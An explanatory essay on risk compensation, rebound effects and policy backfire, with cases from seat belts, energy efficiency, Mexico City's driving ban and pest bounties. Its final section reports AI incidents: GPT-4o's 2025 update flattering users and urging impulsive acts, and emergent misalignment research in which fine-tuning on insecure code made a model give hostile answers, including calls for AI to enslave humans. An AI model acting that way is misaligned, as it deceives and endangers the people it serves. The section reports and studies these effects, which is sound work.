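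Careless driving could explain the shortfall if it raised everyone's risk by 2%, but deaths outside cars should then rise by 2% as well. Cohen and Einav estimate that these deaths fell by 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.8% to +2.0%. The explanation therefore fits only at the upper end of the interval, where the offset share would be about 60%.

A better explanation is that cautious drivers, who are already less likely to crash, are also more likely to obey a belt law. The drivers who stayed unbelted were probably the ones who most needed a belt. A forecast that treats the two groups alike will overestimate the law's benefit even if nobody changes how they drive.

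Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They doubt that other changes could have hidden a large benefit from belts. But Americans also drove more miles and acquired smartphones in those years, and LibreTexts lists phone use as a suspected cause of the recent lack of progress.

### The best evidence that people compensate

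Some experiments have found that people take more risks when they have more protection. In a Dutch study described by the safety magazine ISHN, drivers who habitually refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request, then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without belts. But these drivers were unusual, and an experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts once wearing a belt becomes a habit. In Newfoundland, where a law required ordinary drivers to wear belts, observers found no change in speeds or following distances.

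Airbags may have had a larger effect. Reason's *Subtle Impact* reports a 1995 study by Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, which found that drivers of cars with airbags were in more accidents and caused more of them, cancelling the benefit to drivers and putting others at greater risk. Many cars then lacked airbags, so people who expected to drive aggressively may have been more likely to buy a car that had them. Research on electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, has a similar weakness. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) notes that earlier studies had not considered who chose to buy the system or how drivers adapted to it over the years.

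The World Economic Forum describes an experiment in which roofers worked on a six-metre-high roof in virtual reality. Their risk-taking rose by 55% when they wore full safety gear. The result shows that protective gear can change behaviour, but because nobody can fall off a virtual roof, it is weak evidence of how much behaviour would change on a real one.

### Helmets, vaccines and masks

Reviews of other protective measures have found much less support for risk compensation.

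| Protective measure | Evidence reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle helmets | 23 studies | 2 support risk compensation, 3 are mixed, 18 do not support it |
| HPV vaccination | 20 studies | No link with riskier sex |
| Pills to prevent HIV | Up to 5 trials for each infection | No clear rise in other sexually transmitted infections |
| Face masks | 6 randomised trials | No fall in hand washing, and a rise in 2 trials |

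The helmet figures come from Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*. Both supportive studies came from the same British laboratory. In one, motorists left less room when overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet, which would be a reaction by the motorists, not the cyclist. In the other, helmet wearers took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon.

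Counting studies makes the case against risk compensation look stronger than it is. Ten of the 23 studies suggested that people who wear helmets cycle more safely, but cautious people are more likely to wear one, so these studies cannot show whether a helmet changes how a person rides. Only three studies measured how cyclists rode both with and without a helmet, and the review found that none of them supported the theory. In one of the three, however, cyclists used to wearing helmets rode more slowly without one. The reviewers argue that this does not count because the theory is about what happens when people put helmets on. That is a strict reading of the theory, since these cyclists' speed did depend on whether they wore a helmet.

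The other rows come from *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020). People vaccinated against a virus that causes cervical cancer were, if anything, less likely to have unprotected sex, although critics had feared that the vaccine would encourage it. None of the mask trials was designed to test risk compensation, and none measured whether people with masks stood closer together, an obvious worry during the pandemic.

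Mantzari and colleagues put more trust in randomised trials of HIV pills than in an earlier review of observational studies, which had found signs of riskier behaviour. Randomisation removes differences between people who take the pills and those who don't, but in a placebo-controlled trial neither group knows whether it has the real pill, so both may be equally careful. Trials that compared the pills with no pill avoid this problem, but pooling them with the others would dilute any effect.

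Mantzari and colleagues call risk compensation a dead horse that needs burying. Their evidence makes it unlikely that people's reactions completely offset the benefits of the measures in the table. They are more cautious about driving, which they describe as one of the most contested areas, and accept that partial compensation may occur under some conditions.

### How the rebound effect works

Energy economists use the term "rebound effect" for the share of expected energy savings that people's reactions offset. A car that uses less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner may drive further.

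The size of this response depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in driving for each 1% change in its cost. Suppose that a new engine cuts fuel use, and therefore the fuel cost of each kilometre, by 20%, and that the elasticity is −0.2. Multiplying the two gives a 4% increase in driving. If the elasticity stays the same all the way down, the exact figure is slightly higher:

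0.8^(−0.2) ≈ 1.046

The owner drives 4.6% further on 80% as much fuel per kilometre, so total fuel use is 0.8 × 1.046, or about 84%, of what it was. The saving is about 16% instead of 20%, so the rebound is about 18%. For small improvements, the rebound roughly equals the elasticity without its minus sign. Fuel use would not fall at all if the owner drove 25% further, which would require an elasticity of −1.

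The owner also has money left over. A household that used to spend $1,000 a year on petrol now spends about $836. If it spends the other $164 on things that take a tenth as much energy per dollar as petrol, they use as much energy as $16 worth of petrol. That is another 8% of the expected $200 saving, which brings the total rebound to about 26%.

Measured responses are about this size. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner estimate in their review that the direct rebound in rich countries is roughly 5–25% for most uses, and that the total is about 20–40% once it includes how people spend the money they save. The UK Energy Research Centre concluded that the direct rebound for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries was probably below 30%.

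Rebound percentages measure only energy, so they omit other side effects of efficiency rules. An article from the Hoover Institution, a free-market think tank, describes a study of American fuel-economy standards by Robert Crandall and John Graham. Making a car lighter is one of the surest ways to make it more efficient, and the standards reduced the average weight of 1989 models by 470 pounds (about 213 kg). Lighter cars protect their occupants less well in a crash. Crandall and Graham estimated that the weight reduction would cause 2,200–3,900 extra occupant deaths over the cars' first ten years. This effect came from manufacturers' reaction to the standards and could have occurred even if nobody drove further. The estimate covers only occupants, so it leaves out any benefit to people hit by the lighter cars.

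### Why studies of whole economies find more rebound

The idea that rebound can exceed 100% goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Modern studies of whole economies do not usually find rebound above 100%, but they find much more than studies of households do. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed this research in 2021 and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In the same year, Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated a rebound of around 100% in the United States after four years.

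One reason for the difference is that a comparison between households cannot detect an effect that all of them share. When millions of drivers buy less fuel, its price falls, and everyone else buys more. Suppose that a 1% fall in price raises demand by d% and reduces supply by s%. The share of the saving lost in this way is

d / (s + d)

When efficient cars reduce demand for fuel, its price falls and people use more of it. If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity demanded by 0.3% and reduces the quantity supplied by 0.6%, a third of the fuel saving is lost. A researcher who compares owners of efficient and inefficient cars will miss this loss entirely, because both groups pay the same lower price.

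Efficiency can also make an economy grow. A steelmaker that needs less energy can sell its steel more cheaply, so builders and carmakers use more of it, and new industries may become profitable. Household studies leave out most of these effects. The effects are probably largest for technologies that many industries use, such as the steam engines Jevons wrote about, and small for refrigerators.

But the larger estimates are also less reliable, because nobody can observe how much energy the United States would have used if efficiency had not improved. Some researchers use models of the economy, whose results depend heavily on assumptions about how easily firms can replace labour and machinery with energy. Others, including Bruns and colleagues, infer efficiency gains from changes in energy use that prices and economic growth do not explain. If they mistake some other change for a gain in efficiency,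 their estimate of the rebound will be wrong.

The two kinds of study also often consider different improvements. A costless invention makes people richer, and they spend the extra money. An efficiency rule that raises the price of refrigerators leaves them with less to spend, so it should cause less rebound. A rebound estimate of 100% for inventions therefore does not mean that efficiency rules are useless. Household studies give a reasonable forecast for one appliance rule, but their estimates are too low for a change that affects the world price of energy or the growth of whole industries.

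### When reactions are large

People have to notice a change before they can react to it. Drivers see what they pay for fuel, and someone who crushes an OxyContin pill finds out at once that it has turned to gel. But a teenager vaccinated against a cancer that might develop decades later has no daily reminder of being protected.

Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers adapt only if they also have a motive and the opportunity. A belt makes a crash less deadly, but a belted driver who speeds may save only a few minutes and still risks a fine, a wrecked car and painful injuries. The simple textbook model described earlier leaves out these other risks, which is one reason to expect real drivers to compensate less than it predicts.

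People react more when reacting is easy. A new rule required American bakers and restaurant chains to declare sesame on food labels. According to the Hoover Institution article, many found it easier to add sesame and declare it than to keep stray seeds out, which left people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from. Switching to heroin was also easy for many OxyContin users, and some residents of Mexico City could get round a driving ban by buying a second car. Owners of efficient cars spend less on fuel per mile, but driving still takes time, which limits how much more they will drive.

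Few people need to react if each reaction does a lot of harm:

offset share = share of people who react × harm per reaction ÷ direct benefit per person

At the death rates given earlier, heroin was more than three times as deadly as painkillers, so 30% of users switching to it was enough to cancel the whole benefit. An efficient car uses no more fuel on an extra kilometre than on any other, so its owner would have to drive a quarter further to cancel the saving.

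People's reactions can also add to the benefit. COSSA (2023), an association of social science organisations, describes two groups of delivery drivers whose goal was to stop completely at intersections at least 80% of the time. One group had helped set the goal, while managers had imposed it on the other. Both groups met it, but only the group that had helped set it also began to use turn signals and seat belts more.

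## Mexico City's driving ban and bounties on pests

People with safer cars or more efficient appliances offset only a modest part of the benefit by changing their behaviour. Other policies are famous for making the problem worse. Mexico City's ban on drivers using their cars one day a week probably did fail to clean the air, but probably not mainly because drivers bought second cars to get round it, which is the usual explanation. There is almost no evidence for the story that people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to claim a reward for dead ones, though a similar scheme in colonial Hanoi did go wrong.

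### How Davis tested the driving ban

In November 1989, Mexico City responded to record air pollution with Hoy No Circula ("today it does not circulate"), which banned most cars from the road one weekday a week. The day depended on the last digit of the number plate, so cars with plates ending in 5 or 6 could not be driven on Mondays. The ban covered 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 a day, according to Resources for the Future's *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*.

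Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used frequent readings from monitoring stations to look for a sudden change on the day the ban began. In simplified form, the method fits this equation:

pollution = b × ban + smooth trend + weather and time of day + error

Here "ban" is 0 before the start date and 1 after it. A growing economy or cleaner engines change pollution gradually, so the smooth trend accounts for them, and b measures any sudden change when the ban began. If the ban had reduced pollution immediately, b would be negative. Davis found no evidence of an improvement for any pollutant in any version of the analysis.

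Late-night and weekend pollution rose relative to weekday pollution, which is consistent with drivers moving trips to hours outside the ban. Davis also found that the number of registered vehicles had risen, and concluded that people had bought extra cars, many of them old and polluting. Resources for the Future estimates the cost of the inconvenience to drivers at over $300 million a year, or about $130 per vehicle owner.

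### Whether pollution rose or merely failed to fall

Gallego, Montero and Salas (2012), in *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use*, reached a different result by focusing on carbon monoxide, nearly all of which came from vehicles. They compared the two years before the ban with the two years after, adjusting for weather and economic activity.

| Time of week | First month | Long run |
|---|---|---|
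| Weekday morning peak | −13% | +11% |
| Weekday off-peak | −9% | +9% |
| Weekend | No fall | About +20% |

If the fall in the first month was the direct effect, people's reactions then added 24 percentage points at the morning peak. That would be an offset share of about 185%, so the ban would have backfired. Gallego and colleagues think households obeyed at first, partly because the government had announced the ban as a three-month measure, but bought more cars within about a year.

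The long-run figures are less certain than the short-run ones. Mexico was coming out of a long recession when the ban began, and the recovery would also have put more cars on the road. The ban did not apply at weekends, so the large weekend increase could have come from either the ban or the recovery. Gallego and colleagues had no data from a comparable Mexican city to help separate the two.

Davis's result is sensitive to method too. *Evaluating Public Policies with High Frequency Data* reanalyses the ban and reports that reasonable changes in approach can dramatically alter the conclusion. But *The Effect of Saturday Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, a second study by Davis, also found little evidence of cleaner air on Saturdays after the city extended the ban to that day in 2008. Neither ozone nor airborne particles, the two pollutants that matter most for health, decreased.

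### How much second cars can explain

Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, repeated Davis's test of vehicle registrations and then ran it on places without a driving ban. The table gives their estimates as percentages.

| Area | Estimated jump in registered vehicles |
|---|---|
| Mexico City | 22% |
| Aguascalientes (no ban) | 20% |
| Querétaro (no ban) | 18% |
| Puebla (no ban) | 17% |
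| Whole country | 18% |

Registrations rose almost as much where nobody had a reason to evade a ban, so most of the increase probably had another cause, such as the economic recovery. But the estimates rest on only about 30 annual figures and could not rule out a modest extra rise in Mexico City.

The idea that second cars defeated the ban goes back to the economists Gunnar Eskeland and Tarhan Feyzioglu, who found in 1997 that petrol consumption had risen more than they expected. Their only measure of the economy was the number of international phone calls. Their model of household decisions predicted that slightly more households would give up a car than buy another. Guerra and Reyes point out that Eskeland and Feyzioglu set this prediction aside because used-car sales had risen and most observers believed that more households had bought another car than had given one up.

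Household surveys suggest that few people evaded the ban by buying a second car. Only 1.2% of Mexico City households owned two cars that were both likely to be subject to it. If, for example, 40 in every 100 households have one restricted car and drive it every weekday, the ban removes 8 cars a day. If 1.2 households then buy a second car and drive both whenever they can, they add about one car a day (1.2 × 0.8), which offsets 12% of the reduction. Even if the second cars were three times as dirty, they would offset only 36% of the fall in pollution.

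The survey took place after the city had exempted newer, cleaner cars, so households with a second restricted car may have been more common in the early 1990s. Gallego and colleagues also found the largest effects in middle-income areas, where their model predicted households would be most likely to buy another car.

But drivers had cheaper ways to avoid the ban. Households with older, restricted cars tended to use them only two or three weekdays a week, so they could easily move a trip from Monday to Tuesday. Other drivers broke the rule or avoided heavily policed areas. Households with one restricted car drove about as much as similar households whose car could qualify for an exemption.

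Bans in other cities have had mixed results. Of the 40 studies that Guerra and Reyes reviewed, 20 found less pollution or congestion, 9 found no effect or an increase, and 11 had mixed findings. Most of the Beijing studies found an improvement. People there cannot easily buy a second car because they must first win a lottery for the right to buy one.

### Where the cobra story comes from

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras in Delhi, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. According to *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024), the German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book.

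The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the breeding rumour to other parts of India. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in the south, offered two annas for each venomous snake. People turned in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The government paid out £15,728 in a year, then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper reported that September that some people had allegedly bred cobras for the money, but added that the supply of wild ones seemed unlimited.

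In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, though it cited no case of it. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about rumours of breeding from two districts. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, called breeding "highly improbable" in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887) and knew of no case of cobras breeding in confinement. He thought the rumours arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward if the young were venomous. This was a mild form of what the story describes, since some of those hatchlings would have died anyway.

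The Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group that wants people to drop the term, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Some breeding could have escaped the authorities' notice. But in the story, breeders also released their snakes in Delhi, and none of the nineteenth-century passages the group quotes mentions this.

The best-documented trial also shows that the British saw the danger. In 1873 Edward Nicholson tested a reward of eight annas per cobra in Bangalore, and villagers brought in as many as 20 at a time. When he cut the reward to three annas, they brought in considerably fewer. His report, quoted in the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), concluded that a low reward would barely reduce the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could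 sell them. The chief commissioner agreed that offering no reward was best.

### Tails in Hanoi and at an American army base

The evidence for Hanoi's rat bounty is much better. The historian Michael Vann described it in a 2003 article based on French colonial archives, and the graphic history by Vann and Clarke reprints documents from the period. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* recounts that rats had begun to appear in the toilets of Hanoi's smartest houses, and that cases of bubonic plague followed. In 1902 the government offered one cent for each rat's tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, because catchers had cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed. Vann also reports that people raised rats on the outskirts of the city.

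In 2007–2008 the US Army offered $40 for each wild pig's tail at Fort Benning in Georgia, and the number of pigs increased. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army, but Stephen Ditchkoff and colleagues, who studied the scheme in 2017, concluded that other effects mattered more. Hunters put out food to attract the pigs, which helped the pigs breed and their young survive. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, although a few surviving males can father as many piglets as before.

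### When a token is worth producing

Governments pay for skins or tails as evidence of success because they cannot easily observe how many pests remain. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people have an incentive to manipulate it. If people can profit by handing in tails without killing the rats, the number of tails no longer tracks the number of rats killed.

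Whether people rear animals for the bounty depends on the reward, the cost of catching a wild animal and the cost of rearing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 8 and rearing costs 5. While wild animals are common, catching one might cost 2, so people hunt. As the animals become scarce, that cost rises, and once it passes 5, people switch to rearing. The government then keeps paying, but the wild population stops falling. If rearing costs 10 instead, nobody does it, and people hunt until catching an animal costs 8.

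Cobras were probably like the second case. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government of India, argued in 1891 that breeding them could never pay because they take so long to grow. Rats grow quickly, and supplying a tail cost even less than supplying a whole rat, because the catcher could keep the rat to breed.

In this example, breeding pests for the bounty wastes money but does not increase the number of wild animals. The wild population rises above its original level only if breeders release enough animals, and the release is the part of the cobra story with the least evidence.

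### Timber cut early to avoid habitat protection

Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may lose the right to fell trees where a protected species lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so owners can keep it away by felling their pines before the trees grow old.

Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to woodpeckers were more likely to fell their trees, and felled them younger. Daowei Zhang estimated in 2004 that owners were 25% more likely to fell trees if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile.

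The offset share also depends on how much habitat the law saves and how many neighbours react, so this figure alone does not determine it. Suppose 100 owners have woodpeckers, and 20 of them would have felled their trees if the law had allowed it. Of 200 neighbours without woodpeckers, 40 would have felled anyway, and fear of regulation raises this to 50. If all plots are equally valuable as habitat, the law saves 20 plots but causes the loss of 10, an offset of 50%. With 400 such neighbours, the offset would be 100%.

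### What repetition adds to an anecdote

Retellings of the cobra story are vague and disagree about details. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra, quoted in The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012), attributed the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever" and said it paid for skins. In Lucas and Fuller's economics journal article *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (2018), the bounty was for tails. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) called the story apocryphal, but people still repeat it. Mark Twain had joked about Indians raising snakes for a bounty nearly a century before Siebert's book.

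The explanation for Mexico City's failure spread in a similar way. Of the 235 papers that Guerra and Reyes reviewed, 145 mentioned second cars, including one about warning Californians of a fungal disease, but only nine tested whether driving bans led people to buy them.

Repeating an unverified report, even a hundred times, adds no evidence. People keep retelling the cobra story partly because it is surprising and partly because its mechanism is plausible, so they see little need to check it. The mechanism did operate in Hanoi, but that does not show that it operated in Delhi.

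### Failure, offset and backfire

Failure lies between a partial offset and a backfire: the policy's target ends up about where it would have been anyway.

| Policy | Target | Best-supported verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City's driving ban | Air pollution | Failure, possibly backfire |
| Delhi's cobra bounty | Number of cobras | No good evidence that it happened |
| Bangalore's cobra bounty | Number of cobras | Failure, abandoned after a trial |
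| Hanoi's rat bounty | Number of rats | Failure, with backfire unproven |
| Fort Benning's pig bounty | Number of pigs | Probable backfire |
| Woodpecker protection | Nesting habitat | Offset of unknown size |

Nobody can tell from the number of tails handed in whether Hanoi ended up with more rats. Fort Benning is the clearest backfire on the list, but the number of pigs there might have grown somewhat even without the bounty. Because these cases are famous, we can learn little from them about how often policies backfire. Few of the crime prevention programmes discussed earlier backfired.

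A policy that fails because people avoid it may work if the government changes the incentives for avoiding it. Santiago exempted cleaner cars from its driving restrictions. Guerra and Reyes cite research that found the city then had a smaller share of old, dirty cars than similarly wealthy places elsewhere in Chile. Drivers still avoided the restrictions, but they did so by buying cleaner cars, which helped reduce pollution.

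## Effects of recent AI systems that their makers and users did not expect

Some unexpected effects of recent AI systems arose because training changed more than developers intended. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT caused it to flatter users, and the same year researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Other effects depended on how people used the systems. Results from trials of AI tutors have ranged from clear gains to a clear loss, and students' study habits probably explain part of the difference.

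These cases cannot give a base rate, because nobody seems to have followed a defined group of AI systems from their release, as researchers have done with new drugs. Studies of AI also tend to leave out how people respond to it. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that only 11% considered indirect effects such as rebound. Of those that did, 53% presented AI's effects as mostly positive, compared with 92% of studies of particular applications. Part of the gap probably arises because many of those applications are meant to help the environment.

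### How a narrow change can spread

ChatGPT's answers come from a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on a vast amount of text and then adjust to make the answers more useful. They may adjust the weights again using a small set of examples for a particular job, a step called fine-tuning. The model uses the same weights for every answer, whether the question is about software or a divorce, so a change meant for one kind of answer can affect others, much as a drug in the bloodstream reaches healthy organs as well as the diseased one.

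Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a model has only two weights. One, g, affects answers on every subject, and the other, c, affects only answers about code. The harmfulness of the answers is

code: 2g + c

other subjects: 2g

Both weights start at 0, and developers train the model on harmful code until the code score reaches 1. Raising c to 1 and leaving g at 0 would do this without affecting other subjects. But the standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the score, so g moves twice as fast as c. Training stops when g is 0.4 and c is 0.2, because 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. The score for other subjects is then 0.8, although none of the training examples concerned them.

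Developers could limit the spread by adding good answers on other subjects to the training examples. But they would have to know which subjects to include, just as someone had to think of testing diclofenac on vultures.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI wanted to make the model's personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

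OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In a stage of training called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

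Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. An answer's total reward depends on how much weight each signal gets.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
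| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If three changes each move 10 percentage points of weight to user approval, the candid answer still scores higher after any one of them, but the flattering answer scores higher after all three, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the new reward signal also measured users' immediate approval, so their approval was a poor check on that signal. It was a substitute for the outcome that mattered, like the number of extra heartbeats in the trials of heart rhythm drugs. None of the tests used to approve launches measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the model.

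OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it prominently. That forecast included no number, so a forecast ratio can't be calculated. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not expected this update to cause so much of it.

The flattery was a direct effect of the update, since the model would have flattered people even if they had gone on using ChatGPT as before. Any impulsive decisions people made because of the flattery were an additional effect, but OpenAI does not estimate their number in either of its two accounts. The danger was greater because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI had not made a priority. Doctors had similarly extended the use of the heartburn drug cisapride by giving it to infants.

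The episode lasted five days, compared with five years for rofecoxib. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users could see the flattery for themselves, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. A harm that users did not notice, or that they enjoyed, would probably have lasted longer.

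### How training on insecure code affected other answers

In an experiment published in 2025 and then in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks in which the example answers contained security flaws (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked both models questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. In some answers the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want.

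*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Therefore, neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code in itself was responsible. The effect seems to depend on the model giving flawed code to someone who has no reason to want it. Training on such examples may strengthen a general tendency to harm the user, which corresponds to g in the two-weight example.

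Later research supports this explanation. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that different rounds of fine-tuning led to the same internal representation of general misalignment. General misalignment also fitted the training examples better than misalignment confined to the narrow task, and it was more robust when researchers disturbed the model. These findings help to explain why training favours the general change, but not which other kinds of narrow training will have similarly broad effects.

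The only evidence here of what researchers had expected also comes from Intelligibberish, a website about AI. It reports that AI safety experts, asked in a pre-registered survey whether training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment, failed to predict the result. If they expected no spread, the forecast ratio is undefined, as it is for many drug side effects.

The whole effect was direct, because the researchers questioned the model themselves and no users were involved. The 20% is the share of harmful answers to a specific set of questions, not of all the model's answers. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. Few developers would deliberately train a model on unrequested insecure code, although some might do so by accident if they did not check their training examples.

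Checking the training examples may not be enough, either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used Betley and colleagues' insecure code to make a model misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though someone reading them would have had no reason to expect harm.

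### What AI tutors did to students' results

In June 2024 Sal Khan, the founder of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, predicted that AI tutoring would be the biggest positive transformation that education had ever seen (Cardoso-Silva, 2026, *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*). By April 2026 he was saying that for many students it had been a "non-event".

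Trials published since late 2025 differ on how much students gain. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in randomly chosen classrooms in Sierra Leone built half of their maths lessons around Gemini for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. Randomly chosen year groups practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers.

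Three other trials took place in universities. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor with 30 instructors at one American university. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam.

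The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Programmes with human tutors raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

| Trial | Students | Outcome | Effect (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 in 12 schools | Maths test | +0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) |
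| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial classes in 18 schools | Maths test, per school year | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | One university | Final grades, between sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Supervised exams | +0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | Exam | +0.23 |

Google tested its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and run the maths tests. Gains in Sierra Leone varied widely around the average, with stronger students benefiting more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started the same distance below. Li and colleagues excluded classes whose exams did not reliably prevent students from using AI, which was sensible but not planned in advance.

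The Tennessee result may owe little or nothing to AI, because earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. The lower figures also cover pupils who left the remedial classes as their maths improved. Even 0.14 is only about half the average for human tutoring, and it too combines the effects of the AI tutor and ordinary practice. But the programme cost only about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain could be good value.

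### How far study habits explain the results

An AI tutor can teach well when students work with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for entry to postgraduate courses, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring, defined as a difference of less than about 4 percentage points. This is the closest available measure of the direct effect of AI tutoring, because the study arranged the sessions and students did not have to seek help themselves.

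In Tennessee, nearly all pupils given the tutor, Khanmigo, tried it at least once, but they seldom asked it anything. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not send it noticeably more messages. Discussing the use of the technology as a good tutor, Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat, "The issue is that most students don't use it that way."

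The tutor could work only if pupils used it, and these pupils neglected it. This is not a reaction effect, because they did not change their habits in a way that cancelled a benefit. If the tutor's makers had forecast the 0.3 gain seen with human tutoring, the forecast ratio in Tennessee would be 0.2 to 0.27, and perhaps close to zero for the AI's own contribution. Low use is common elsewhere too. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in which nearly half of the children working without a human helper never used it, and the others averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week.

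The clearest reaction effect comes from an earlier trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report that students who practised with a plain version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than a control group that had practised without it. The offset was therefore above 100%. A version with safeguards caused almost none of this harm. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, thinks the plain version probably harmed learning because students asked it for answers and copied them, whereas the safer version offered hints.

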